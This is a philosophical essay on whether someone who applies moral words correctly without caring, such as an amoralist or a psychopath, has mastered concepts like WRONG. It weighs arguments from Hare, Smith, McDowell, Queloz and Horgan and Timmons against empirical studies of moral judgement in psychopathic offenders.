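Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, which Bromwich retells, makes the second option seem harder to accept. Eugenie, a character in the style of the Marquis de Sade, is well brought up and morally sensitive until some libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but now the good repels her and the wicked attracts her. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that anyone could want to do evil for its own sake. But even if she merely becomes indifferent, the example still raises the question of what she has forgotten, if she understood WRONG before she met the libertines.

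R. M. Hare answered that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. When an amoralist says that stealing is wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. People do sometimes talk this way. A teenager may tell a friend to bring a "respectable" jacket, meaning one that the teenager's grandmother would call respectable, while thinking the idea silly. Hare's answer fits anyone whose use of "wrong" really tracks what other people condemn.

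But Brink pointed out that an amoralist can disagree with everybody about what is wrong. Suppose he lives in a town where everyone approves of public floggings. He says that the floggings are wrong, answers the usual defences of them, and then goes to watch one to pass the time. He can't mean that his neighbours call floggings wrong, since they don't. Hare could say that the amoralist means what better-informed people would call wrong. But to work out for himself what such people would say, and why they would be right, he seems to need the concept WRONG. Smith doesn't rely on Hare's reply. He says that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail", so he still has to explain what they fail at.

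### Colour words without sight

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has a device that lets her apply colour words reliably. She calls the same things red that sighted people do, and because of the same properties. Some philosophers say that she has obviously mastered colour terms, since she uses them as well as anyone. Others say that mastery requires the ability to have the right visual experiences in suitable conditions, so she doesn't really make colour judgements. Smith argues that her reliability can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept it. He thinks externalists who cite the amoralist's reliability are likewise assuming what they need to show.

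Two people can classify things in the same way without understanding the concept in the same way. So an amoralist who classifies acts correctly might still lack mastery of WRONG, just as a blind speaker who classifies colours correctly might lack mastery of RED. But showing that the amoralist does lack mastery requires two further claims. The first is that the blind speaker lacks mastery of RED, which is doubtful given how well real blind adults reason about colour. The second is that motivation is related to WRONG in the same way that visual experience is related to RED. Externalists object that only someone who is already an internalist would accept this.

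There is some reason to doubt the comparison with colour. People normally find out that something is red by looking at it, so the experience comes before the judgement and helps to justify it. Nobody finds out that an act is wrong by noticing a desire to avoid it, since people also want to avoid things that aren't wrong, such as going to the dentist. In the man's case, the motive would have come after he concluded that he ought to vote. Guilt or indignation would be a closer match for colour experience, but a person could have these feelings without being motivated, or the reverse. An internalist can answer that what follows from a judgement may matter to understanding as much as what leads to it. Peacocke's condition for AND, for instance, covers inferences in both directions. However, what people infer from "this is wrong" is another judgement, such as that there is a reason not to do it,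 and an amoralist can make that judgement too.

Bromwich defends internalism by arguing that applying a concept correctly isn't enough for understanding it. She borrows a character from Burge and names him Albert. Albert speaks English well and can reliably identify sofas, but he comes to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under any great weight, and that our memories of sitting on them are largely delusions. Bromwich concludes that Albert applies SOFA correctly without understanding it, and that this possibility isn't specific to moral concepts.

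It isn't clear that Albert fails to understand SOFA. Burge introduces him as someone who has mastered the language and then adopted a strange theory, like the safety engineer who thinks that only procedures are dangerous. Williamson would presumably say that Albert understands the word perfectly and is wrong about furniture. Bromwich also admits that an amoralist needn't have an odd theory of morality. So Albert at best supports the claim that sorting isn't sufficient for mastery, which a sensible externalist can accept.

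Externalists can accept this because the amoralist does much more than sort acts into right and wrong. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman finds it mysterious how somebody who believes a thing is good, but couldn't care less about it, differs effectively from somebody who doesn't believe it. But the man who thought he ought to vote and went home to bed differs from a man who thinks he has no duty to vote. He expects his friend's criticism and thinks it is fair. He infers that his neighbour, who also stayed at home, did wrong unless she had an excuse. If he learns that the polling station burned down that afternoon, he concludes that he no longer ought to have gone. He lacks only the tendency to act on his conclusions.

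Internalists and externalists have each tried to place the burden of proof on the other. Svavarsdóttir describes Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger at no risk to himself. He agrees that he is morally obligated to help, but says he can't be bothered, and later shows no regret. Svavarsdóttir thinks that Patrick may be insincere, or may have a hidden motive to help that something else outweighs, but that he may also simply not care, and internalists have to rule this out in advance. Bromwich replies with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who makes the same judgement and helps. In her case, Bromwich says, externalists are the ones who rule out a possibility, because they deny that Patricia's judgement necessarily moved her.

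The two cases aren't really parallel. An externalist can accept any account of what went on in Patricia's mind and deny only that it *had* to happen whenever someone makes such a judgement, but an internalist has to reject one of the accounts of what went on in Patrick's. Still, ruling out a description in advance is sometimes reasonable. Nobody has to investigate whether a bachelor is married. The two sides disagree about whether Patrick is like the married bachelor, so asking who has the burden of proof does little to settle the dispute.

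Smith has another argument, which doesn't depend on the blind speaker. When good people change their minds about what is right, their motives normally change too. Someone who becomes convinced that she ought to vote for the other party will usually become inclined to do so. Internalists can say that this is what moral judgement involves. Externalists need a separate desire to explain it, and the obvious candidate is a desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks good people would then care about honesty or their friends' welfare only because these things are right, which he calls a fetish. According to a commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, Svavarsdóttir accepts that moral people have a desire of this kind. That doesn't seem so bad, since a woman can love her friends and also want to do right by them when she isn't sure what that involves. Even if Smith is right about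 what moves good people, it would take a further argument to show that someone who isn't good doesn't understand moral terms.

An internalist could still appeal to non-cognitivism, the theory that judging an act wrong consists in having something like a desire or an attitude of disapproval, rather than a belief about the act. On that theory, Patrick has not judged that he ought to help, because he lacks the relevant attitude. Bromwich is right that this doesn't beg the question, since internalism doesn't entail non-cognitivism. But it makes the verdict on the amoralist depend on a theory that is at least as controversial, and one of the best-known objections to it is about whether somebody like Patrick could keep getting the answers right.

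### McDowell's outsider

The objection concerns thick concepts such as KIND, COURAGEOUS and CRUEL, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts with thin ones such as RIGHT and WRONG. Learning that somebody was cruel tells us more about what happened than learning that she acted wrongly. Hare thought that a thick concept has two parts, a description and an attitude. Calling someone courageous describes how he behaves and commends him for it.

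In 1981 John McDowell argued that the two parts often can't be separated. If they could, an outsider could learn the description and ignore the attitude. He could then predict which new acts a community would call courageous without sharing its admiration for them or even trying to make sense of it. McDowell doubted that this was always possible. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs his argument from four premises:

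1. Some moral concepts genuinely apply to things, and using them isn't just a way of venting feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, any concept that genuinely applies picks out a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists whatever anybody values.
3. If a concept picks out a natural kind, an outsider could in principle learn what it applies to.
4. For at least one of these genuine moral concepts, an outsider could not learn this even in principle.

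The last two premises imply that at least one genuine moral concept doesn't pick out a natural kind. If non-cognitivism were true, this concept wouldn't genuinely apply to anything, which contradicts the first premise. So non-cognitivism is false.

The fourth premise is the one that matters for the uncaring speaker, and the variety of cruel acts makes it appealing. People call it cruel to pull the wings off a fly, mimic a stammer, praise a bad singer so that he will perform in public, or leave a lonely man's letters unanswered. These acts have no physical feature in common, and a surgeon's incision usually isn't cruel, even when it hurts more than any of them. Philosophers who follow McDowell call a concept like cruelty *shapeless* at the descriptive level.

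An outsider might identify cruelty better with a psychological description, such as "causing suffering for fun or without minding", which covers most of the list. But a strict teacher may mind her pupils' tears a great deal and still be cruel, if what she hopes to achieve isn't worth their suffering. To judge whether it is, the outsider has to weigh suffering against other things roughly as the community does, and McDowell would say that he is then no longer an outsider.

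Hare replied that even a hard-bitten person who doesn't esteem kindness can recognise the qualities people call kind, and can predict that they will also call someone with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes KIND has a descriptive sense that an outsider like this could pick up. Mimicking a stammer and ignoring letters can both be unkind, but they are not at all similar physically. Mimicking a stammer is physically very similar to an actor's rehearsing a part, so the outsider has to know which similarities count.

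Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, is more willing to grant that the cruel acts look like a jumble from outside. If a group of people share a complicated tendency to react, the things they react to may have nothing else in common, or nothing that an outsider would notice. For example, puns, pratfalls and long silences all make audiences laugh, but they probably don't form a kind apart from that. Blackburn doesn't think this shows that people perceive a special property. In Blomberg's terms, he rejects the second premise, because he allows a concept to apply genuinely to things united only by a shared reaction.

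Blackburn's reply suggests how someone who lacks the reaction might still apply the word to the same things as people who have it. A television producer who finds nothing funny could study audiences' reactions for thirty years and learn to predict quite accurately what they will laugh at. Her use of "funny" would then resemble Hare's inverted-commas use, so a critic could say that she gets the extension right only because she has the concept WHAT AMUSES THEM. The reply therefore makes it more plausible that someone could use an evaluative word correctly without caring, but that person may not have mastered the evaluative concept.

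### The finite learner

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a more general reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Everyone learns moral words from a limited number of examples and then applies them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common descriptively, they would not help anyone classify the next case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each act counts as "wrong" or "permissible", and a child memorizes the results for 200 acts. However good her memory, she would have about one chance in a million (1 in 2^20) of classifying the next 20 correctly. Real children do far better with real moral words, so they must have learned some pattern.

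McDowell's defenders can say that the pattern is evaluative, because the child sees that the new act is cruel in the way the old ones were. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ descriptively, and that the child can go only on what she sees, hears and finds out about the acts. If she can tell cruel acts from kind ones, some of those facts must differ between them. The descriptive pattern may be far too complicated for her to state, just as people can recognise a friend's face or an ungrammatical sentence without being able to say how.

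This seems to mean that cruel acts do have something in common at the descriptive level, though an outsider might not be able to find it. A fruit picker with normal vision can tell ripe strawberries from unripe ones at a glance, but a colour-blind picker may need an instrument to find the difference, even though it is there in the light they reflect. Sympathy and indignation might similarly let human beings detect a pattern that somebody without those feelings would miss. How much of the pattern a learner can pick up without them is an empirical question, and evidence from both people with psychopathy and language models trained on human usage bears on it.

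McDowell also set his outsider a harder task than the amoralist faces. He said explicitly that someone need have no difficulty mastering a concept without sharing the community's admiration, but he doubted that anyone could master it without even trying to understand that admiration. Patrick has grown up among people who help strangers, has heard them explain why, and may fully understand the explanation. So even if McDowell's argument is sound, it doesn't show that Patrick will misclassify new cases.

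### The ethnographer

Bernard Williams described an ethnographer in this middle position. She lives in a community, understands its life from the inside, and can apply its ethical concepts as its members do, but she doesn't share those concepts. Williams thought this possibility was important for moral philosophy.

Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, develops the idea using Adrian Moore's distinction between engaged and disengaged uses of a concept. Moore's example is SHABBAT, the Jewish day of rest. An observant Jew uses the concept in an engaged way. When she sees that it is Shabbat, she takes this as a reason not to work and so doesn't. A visiting anthropologist, who uses it in a disengaged way, may know just as well when Shabbat begins, what it forbids and why it matters to the family she is staying with, and still type up her notes during it. Queloz says that the anthropologist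 has to understand the family's outlook sympathetically, by feeling her way into it, but she doesn't identify with it.

Queloz agrees with McDowell that people must take up a thick concept's evaluative perspective to pick out what it applies to, but adds that doing so in imagination is enough. An ethnographer can become an expert user of a mystical concept and remain unmoved by the reasons that go with it. If Queloz is right, mastering a particular evaluative concept doesn't require caring about what it picks out. This example is more convincing than Smith's blind speaker because there are real anthropologists who are very good at their work.

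It is less clear what follows for WRONG. The anthropologist cares about plenty of other things, such as her own family's customs, and can use these to imagine what Shabbat means to her hosts. Queloz makes the related point that people can step back from one of their own concepts, or one connected set, to ask whether to keep using it, but not from all their concepts at once, because they need the rest to think about the ones in question. An amoralist like Patrick stands back from the whole of morality, but he may still have enough other concerns to draw on, since he presumably cares what happens to himself. A creature that had never cared about anything would have no concerns to draw on, and the anthropologist's example gives us no reason to think that it could do what she does.

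The ethnographer and the amoralist may also not be thinking the same sort of thing. Queloz distinguishes the thought that something is a reason to act from the thought that it is a reason *for people who use a certain concept*. The anthropologist who tells a colleague not to telephone the family because it is Shabbat need only think that the family has a reason not to answer. If Patrick thinks injustice is a reason for people who subscribe to morality, then he is an ethnographer of morality, and Hare was roughly right about him. But Patrick may think that injustice is a reason for anybody to help, himself included, and still not care. He would then be responding to the concept's reasons in his reasoning but not in his feelings or conduct. Engaged use, as Queloz describes it, involves both emotional and rational responsiveness, so this Patrick falls somewhere between the observant Jew and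 the anthropologist, and he is the hardest amoralist for an internalist to explain away.

### Moral Twin Earth

If two speakers can apply a word to the same things but differ in what they do about it, it matters whether the identity of the concept depends on what they apply the word to or on how they act. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that bears on this, adapting one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps isn't H2O, though its inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers agree with Putnam that the word "water" there refers to the other liquid, so an inhabitant who calls a glass of it "water" isn't disagreeing with us.

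Horgan and Timmons were attacking the view that moral words work the way "water" does. *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) explains that, on this view, an act is right if it has the property that causally regulates the concept of rightness, just as H2O regulates the concept WATER. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They argue about what is right, and they normally act on their conclusions and treat them as especially important. But they feel slightly more guilt and less sympathy than we do. As a result, something like conformity to strict duties regulates their use of "right", while something like producing good consequences (let us suppose) regulates ours. We say that it is right to break a promise when this would do much more good, and they say that it isn't.

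If moral words worked like "water", we and the Twin Earthers would both be correct and would have no dispute. Horgan and Timmons think we would instead say that we disagree with the Twin Earthers about what is right. That disagreement requires a shared concept, even though we apply it to different acts. We share the way the word guides conduct and criticism, so this practical role seems to determine which concept we are using. The concept would then have the same extension on both planets, and people on at least one of them would be systematically misapplying it.

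This conclusion depends on an intuition about how to translate imaginary foreigners, and there are other ways to explain that intuition. Sayre-McCord's *Good on Twin Earth* proposes that moral words refer to moral kinds, much as "gold" refers to a natural kind. People's beliefs about a moral kind don't determine what belongs to it, so people with very different moral beliefs can still disagree about the same thing. This would explain the disagreement without relying on practical role alone. But something has to connect both planets' words to the same moral kind, and their shared practical role is the obvious candidate.

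Sinhababu gives a version without a second planet. Suppose a woman discovers that the tendency of acts to make people happy regulates her concept of rightness. Although a chemist who discovers that H2O regulates WATER has found out what water is, the woman hasn't yet found out that making people happy is right. She may still use the same concept to wonder whether she has been too sentimental all her life. So neither what she has applied RIGHT to nor what caused her to do so settles what it correctly applies to.

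The Twin Earthers apply their word to different acts than we do, but they have our concept because their word has the same practical role. On the face of it, this suggests that an amoralist like Patrick may have some other concept, because his word plays no such role in his life, even though he applies it to the same acts as we do.

However, Horgan and Timmons describe how a word works in a whole community, and they say only that people *normally* act on their moral judgements, which leaves room for exceptions. Some internalists allow for these by requiring a link between judgement and motivation only in the community, not in every speaker. Patrick learned "wrong" from people whose conduct it guides, he argues with them about what it applies to, and he accepts correction. If that is enough for Burge's patient to have ARTHRITIS, it should be enough for Patrick to have WRONG.

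A community in which nobody had ever cared would be different. Suppose its members apply a word to all and only wrong acts, but none of them has ever refrained from such an act, regretted one, blamed anyone for one or taught a child to avoid one. It would be hard to defend translating their word as "wrong" rather than as the name of a category that happens to interest them. This conflicts with Greenberg's suggestion that a whole community might judge acts cruel and see no reason against them. Greenberg would say that its members are answerable to a standard they fail to meet. But if their word had never guided anybody's conduct, it is hard to say what would make them answerable to the standard for CRUEL rather than some other standard.

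Even if WRONG is defined partly by its practical role, a person can understand that role without being subject to it. A monk who has given up money may still know what money is for and give good advice about a mortgage. Patrick would be missing part of the concept if he didn't realise that people treat wrongness as a reason to stop, or if he thought that people who objected to his actions were merely classifying them. But he knows why Virginia, the woman who asks him to help, is angry with him, and he doesn't think she has misunderstood anything.

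## Moral concepts in psychopathy

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley thought that his psychopathic patients didn't understand the moral words they used. The patients he described in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) were often clever, and they could discuss right and wrong sensibly while wrecking their own lives and other people's. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2022) quotes a passage in which Cleckley says of one such man that goodness, evil and love "have no actual meaning, no power to move him". The man can repeat the words and insist he understands them. Cleckley compares him to a colour-blind person to whom nobody can explain what he is missing.

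Cleckley's comparison with colour-blindness doesn't distinguish between moral concepts having no meaning for psychopaths and having no power to motivate them. A man with red-green colour-blindness mixes up red and green cards, but many people blind from birth know which things are red and can explain why stop signs are all the same colour. So Cleckley might mean that psychopaths misclassify acts, or that they classify acts correctly but understand them less well than other people do. His evidence was mostly how his patients lived, but a man who doesn't understand that fraud is wrong may live much like one who understands it perfectly and commits fraud anyway. Psychologists have therefore tried to find out more by asking psychopaths questions.

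### When the teacher allows it

The best-known test uses the moral/conventional distinction, which developmental psychologists first studied in children. Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three typically agree that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but say that hitting people or pulling their hair would still be wrong. People also tend to consider moral violations more serious than conventional ones, and to explain why they are wrong by citing the harm they do.

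The task is a promising way to tell whether someone has the concept WRONG or only FORBIDDEN, since someone who has only FORBIDDEN should change his answer about hitting when the teacher drops the rule.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. Blair believed that children learn that hurting people is wrong partly because they find other people's distress unpleasant. Since psychopaths respond weakly to distress, he expected them to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, six of the psychopaths mistakenly said that conventional violations, like moral ones, would be wrong even if a teacher permitted them. The other offenders, as a group, drew the usual distinction. When Blair asked why the acts were wrong, the psychopaths were much less likely than the other offenders to mention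 the victim's welfare.

A patient who hopes to be released has a good reason to condemn everything. He may be unable to tell which rules matter morally and play safe by treating them all as if they did, or he may be able to tell and be exaggerating. The other offenders presumably wanted to look good too, yet they still drew the distinction, which somewhat favours the first explanation. But psychopaths may try harder than most people to manage the impression they make, since lying and manipulation count towards a person's score on the checklist.

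Ten men is also a very small sample. If six out of ten fail a test, the true failure rate among similar men could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. Sackris adds in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that all ten were white, and that Blair scored them from their files and left out four of the checklist's items. Sackris also notes that Blair didn't report how many scored below 30, though their adjusted average was 31.6. Blair could not fully replicate the result in a second study of adults or in one of children. By Larsen's count in May 2019, other publications had cited the original study 1,723 times and those two follow-ups 346 and 163 times.

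The test also has problems. Some moral wrongs do depend on permission. For example, it is wrong to ride off on a friend's bicycle unless she has said you may. Researchers also gave adult offenders scenarios written for children, so an offender who says that talking in class is wrong no matter what the teacher thinks may not be answering carefully.

### Removing the reason to condemn everything

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders who wanted to impress the researchers had to try to answer correctly instead of condemning everything. They told 109 incarcerated offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong, meaning wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to say which half.

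Performance did not get worse as total psychopathy scores rose, though it should have if psychopaths couldn't tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Intelligence did predict performance, and so did scores on some components of the checklist. The total score mixes emotional traits with others, so it could show little effect even if some of its parts had one. *Rational, emotional, or both?* used a different task and found that the four components of the PCL-R had contrasting relationships with people's decisions in moral dilemmas.

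Another, more philosophical doubt is that an offender could do well by predicting most people's answers, because Aharoni and colleagues relied on what most people think to decide in advance which acts counted as moral violations. He might use "wrong" only in R. M. Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong. But he would have to predict not only which acts people condemn, but which they would still condemn if nobody had made a rule. As he draws more of these distinctions, it becomes harder to say how his concept differs from WRONG.

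*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study of American workers with different levels of psychopathy. The researchers asked some of them whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Psychopathy should be related equally to both sets of answers if it affects only people's knowledge of society's standards, and only to the personal answers if it affects only their own standards. The results suggested that it affects both, so people with high scores may know slightly less about what others condemn, as well as disagreeing with them. However, the participants were internet volunteers, and probably few of them were psychopaths by any clinical standard.

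### Fourteen psychopaths and a runaway trolley

People can know that others disapprove of hitting without understanding much. Dilemmas are a better test of understanding because they often have no standard answer to remember. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 men from the general population. Of the 21 dilemmas they used, seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

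Ordinary people are much more willing to do impersonal harm than personal harm. In a separate sample, 672 Dutch volunteers said yes to 75% of the impersonal dilemmas and 37% of the personal ones. All three groups of men showed this pattern, and Cima and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either kind of dilemma. The psychopaths did differ emotionally from the others. In a stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose in both comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopaths.

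This result is surprising if people learn the moral difference between flipping a switch and pushing someone by feeling it. It also bears on Kauppinen's prediction that people who can't feel guilt will misjudge novel situations. In one of these dilemmas, someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find everyone in the bunker. Few people have faced that decision, and the psychopaths' answers looked much like everyone else's.

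However, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. With groups of 14 and 35, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The psychopaths said yes more often than the comparison groups in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, and in four the gap was between 20% and 40%. Cima and colleagues regard these gaps as noise, and they may be right, but a larger sample might have shown otherwise.

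It is also unclear whether all 14 men met the study's cut-off for psychopathy. Cima and colleagues counted anyone with a PCL-R score of at least 26 as a psychopath, instead of the usual 30. They report a mean of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 8.6, but if every score was between 26 and the maximum of 40, a group with that mean couldn't have a standard deviation much above 4. Either some of the men scored below 26 or there is a mistake in the table.

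Another problem is that Cima and colleagues asked people what they would do ("Would you X?"), not whether it would be wrong. A man might say he would push the stranger and still think it wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* suggests that the two questions can have different answers. This makes the Dutch result more surprising, since a question about choice ought to reveal a difference. The same paper lists three studies in which people with more psychopathic traits were readier to sacrifice one person for many, and four in which they weren't.

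Cima and colleagues knew that the psychopaths might be lying, so they also asked direct questions, such as how important it is not to steal. The psychopaths scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the men from the general population, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. But this is a weak check on lying, because it is much easier to guess the respectable answer to a question about stealing than to one about smothering a baby.

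### Harming someone by accident

The clearest difference is in judgments of accidental harm. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners short stories that varied what somebody intended and what happened. For example, a woman might poison a friend by putting white powder in her coffee, believing it to be sugar, or she might put in sugar, believing it to be poison. The psychopaths judged attempted and intentional harms much as the other prisoners did, but they found accidental harms more permissible.

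It seems plausible, as Young and colleagues suggest, that most people are moved by the victim's suffering even when they know that nobody meant any harm, and that psychopaths are moved less. But it isn't obvious that the psychopaths were mistaken. Many philosophers would say that a woman who reasonably believes she is adding sugar to a friend's coffee does nothing wrong, however badly it turns out. If so, the psychopaths were closer to the truth than the other prisoners, and their weak emotions may have helped. A difference in moral judgement shows a poorer understanding of WRONG only if the ordinary answer is right.

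Judging that it can be right to push one man to save five in the trolley problem doesn't show that someone lacks the concept WRONG. Utilitarians make this judgment, and nobody denies that they have the concept.

### How much psychopaths differ

In 2018 Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld published a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had only small correlations with moral judgement, between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would mean psychopathy accounted for 4% of the variation in people's answers. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld concluded that the differences were not robust and didn't fit the popular belief that psychopaths profoundly lack moral values and can't make moral judgements.

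It helps to separate three abilities that these studies tend to mix together:

| Ability | Main evidence | How psychopaths differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting acts into right and wrong | Cima and colleagues; Young and colleagues; the meta-analysis | Little or not at all on average, but more lenient about accidents |
| Giving reasons for a verdict | Blair's 1995 study; earlier interviews about moral development | They mentioned victims' welfare less often in Blair's study; several of the earlier interview studies found no deficit |
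| Treating wrongness as independent of rules | Blair's 1995 study; Aharoni and colleagues | Six of Blair's ten treated conventions as moral too; total psychopathy score made no difference among 109 offenders |

The second row deserves more attention than it has had. Suppose a man says that hitting people is wrong, agrees that it would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, and when asked why, says "because you can't go round hitting people". He has classified the act correctly and passed Blair's test, but he hasn't mentioned that hitting hurts people, which seems to be the main reason it is wrong. People don't always mention what is obvious, though, and a man who doesn't care about victims has less reason to bring them up. Researchers could find out more by offering him several explanations and asking which is best, or by asking him about a case in which the blow doesn't hurt.

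The average may also hide differences in particular areas. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. The study separated judgements about distress from judgements about physical injury and did find an effect of psychopathy. Its participants came from the general population, so it is unclear how far the result extends to psychopaths in prison.

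Age may matter too. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) found a wider range of moral abnormalities in young offenders with psychopathic traits than other studies have found in adults. They suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may have become better at giving acceptable answers. If the second explanation is right, tests of adults underestimate these abnormalities, which is a problem for every study that relies on prisoners' self-reports.

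### Whether psychopaths lack the concept

The philosopher Jesse Prinz draws the most radical conclusion. According to Sackris, Prinz holds that psychopaths only seem to comprehend morality and either have no moral concepts or have ones fundamentally different from ours. This follows from his theory of moral belief. As Larsen explains it, believing that murder is wrong means having a lasting disposition to feel disapproval of murder. A person can have this disposition while feeling nothing at the moment, but someone without it doesn't have the belief, even if he says murder is wrong.

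In Prinz's version of the Mary thought experiment, Mary grows up alone, without moral feelings, and then shuts herself away to read the great works of moral philosophy. She learns that some philosophers tell people to maximise pleasure and others to act on principles everyone could follow. Prinz thinks she doesn't take a moral standpoint of her own until some of the acts she reads about begin to disturb her.

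One objection is that psychopaths aren't like this Mary. Larsen points out that they have emotions, even if these are weaker than other people's, and contrasts them with patients whose brain injuries have left them with almost no emotion. One such patient, whom Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described in 1983, lay awake without speaking. After recovering, she explained that she'd had nothing to say because nothing mattered. Blaiklock similarly suggests that a creature with no emotions might just sit there, but psychopaths don't. If a moral belief is a disposition to feel disapproval, a man who feels some disapproval of murder has such a belief.

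Prinz could reply that psychopaths have the wrong feelings, such as annoyance at getting caught. If so, the tests can't support or refute his view, because he can always say that psychopaths sort acts correctly by using a stand-in for WRONG. The case for his view then rests on a theory that many philosophers reject. Burge's patient has the concept ARTHRITIS even though he believes he has arthritis in his thigh. It would also be strange if a psychopath who knows which acts are wrong, can usually tell them from breaches of etiquette and argues with his lawyer about them had a weaker claim to the concept WRONG than that patient has to ARTHRITIS.

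Shaun Nichols gives feelings a more limited role. He thinks people learn norms, and that strong feelings make some of those norms seem to hold no matter what anyone in authority says. In one experiment, he asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Most said this would be wrong even if the host had allowed it, and those who were harder to disgust were less likely to say so. By analogy, a psychopath might know that there are norms against both talking in class and hitting, but lack the feeling that makes hitting seem wrong even if the teacher allows it.

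Blair's result doesn't clearly support Nichols, because the men erred in the opposite direction from the one his account predicts. If weak feelings make norms seem to depend on authority, psychopaths should have said that a teacher could permit hitting. Instead they said that a teacher couldn't permit talking. A defender of Nichols can reply that the men wanted to look good, but then their answers are better evidence of what they wanted than of what they felt. People also treat the spitting guest's behaviour as wrong whatever the rules, though he harms nobody. So someone could pass the moral/conventional task by tracking disgust, and someone who failed it might still have the concept WRONG.

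### Knowing and not caring

Contrary to Prinz, Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but "simply don't care". This fits most of the evidence better than Prinz's view. It also fits the histories of many psychopaths, who hide what they have done, invent excuses, and can tell when somebody has wronged *them*.

Cima and colleagues' data don't quite establish that the psychopathic men knew right from wrong but didn't care. A yes or no to "Would you X?" doesn't show that someone knows what is right, and the study didn't measure whether the men cared about their own moral verdicts. Cima and colleagues inferred indifference from the men's crimes and flat emotions. But the non-psychopathic offenders had committed similar crimes, including murder and sexual offences, and nobody supposes that all of them were indifferent to morality. People also do wrong because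 they are impulsive, drunk or desperate.

A motivational internalist can object that no one can fully understand wrongness without caring about it. Examples of psychopaths can't settle this dispute, because internalists will take a psychopath's indifference to show that he doesn't understand wrongness, while their opponents will say that he understands it and doesn't care.

David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths have an emotional deficiency, that this makes them insensitive to moral reasons, and that they are therefore not morally responsible. Stephen Finlay replies that the argument relies on ambiguities. Being insensitive to a reason could mean not being moved by it or not recognising it. A man who feels nothing for his victim is certainly insensitive in the first sense, but only the second would affect his understanding, and a deficit in feeling need not be a deficit in understanding.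 For example, someone can understand exactly why a joke about his brother hurts him without minding that it does.

This criticism of the inference seems right. It shows that psychopaths' coldness doesn't prove they fail to recognise moral reasons, though it doesn't show that they do recognise them. Shoemaker would need independent evidence that psychopaths overlook reasons other people notice. The best candidate is Blair's finding, based on ten people, that they seldom mention victims' welfare.

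### Half a concept, or a weaker feeling

Victor Kumar takes a middle position, claiming that psychopaths make only "proto moral judgments" (quoted in Sackris). On this view, their grasp of morality is impaired but not absent, much as a five-year-old who knows that three times three is nine has an impaired grasp of multiplication.

If this means that psychopaths possess WRONG but haven't mastered it, it avoids the worst problems of Prinz's view. Someone with a proto-concept can still believe that theft is wrong, disagree with other people about it, and be mistaken. But it is hard to say what the psychopath's concept lacks, except by pointing to his feelings and conduct. The five-year-old can't multiply four by seven, whereas the psychopath can apparently do most of what researchers have asked of him. If a proto-judgement is *by definition* one that lacks the usual feelings, then psychopaths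 make proto-judgements, but this does not yet tell us anything about them beyond their lack of those feelings.

Kumar has also claimed, in a book with Richmond Campbell, that psychopaths are incapable of moral education. This claim is easier to test. It is false if young offenders with psychopathic traits actually reason better about morality as they grow older, but it may be true if they only learn to give better answers in interviews. Researchers could find out which is happening by following the same people for some years and giving them tasks, like the forced choice, that reward accuracy instead of severity.

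Larsen suggests that psychopaths have every kind of emotion other people have, but at lower intensity, like someone whose eyesight is poor in general but who isn't blind to any particular colour. He then distinguishes whether a moral judgement is positive or negative from how strong it is. Because even weak disapproval is negative, a psychopath should say, as anyone else would, that murder and bullying are both wrong and that murder is worse. Psychopaths should differ from other people only in *how* wrong they think these acts are.

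On this view, a theory based on emotion should predict the results that others treat as failures to find a deficit. Most researchers have asked whether an act is wrong, when they should have asked how wrong it is. Larsen admits that degrees of wrongness are difficult to study. If a psychopath's feelings about everything are half as strong as other people's, he will still rank acts in the same order, and he may also give them the same numbers on a rating scale. Larsen suggests looking for a threshold instead. Most people think that some wrongs, such as a cruel practical joke, are not serious enough to be illegal. A psychopath might put more wrongs in that category.

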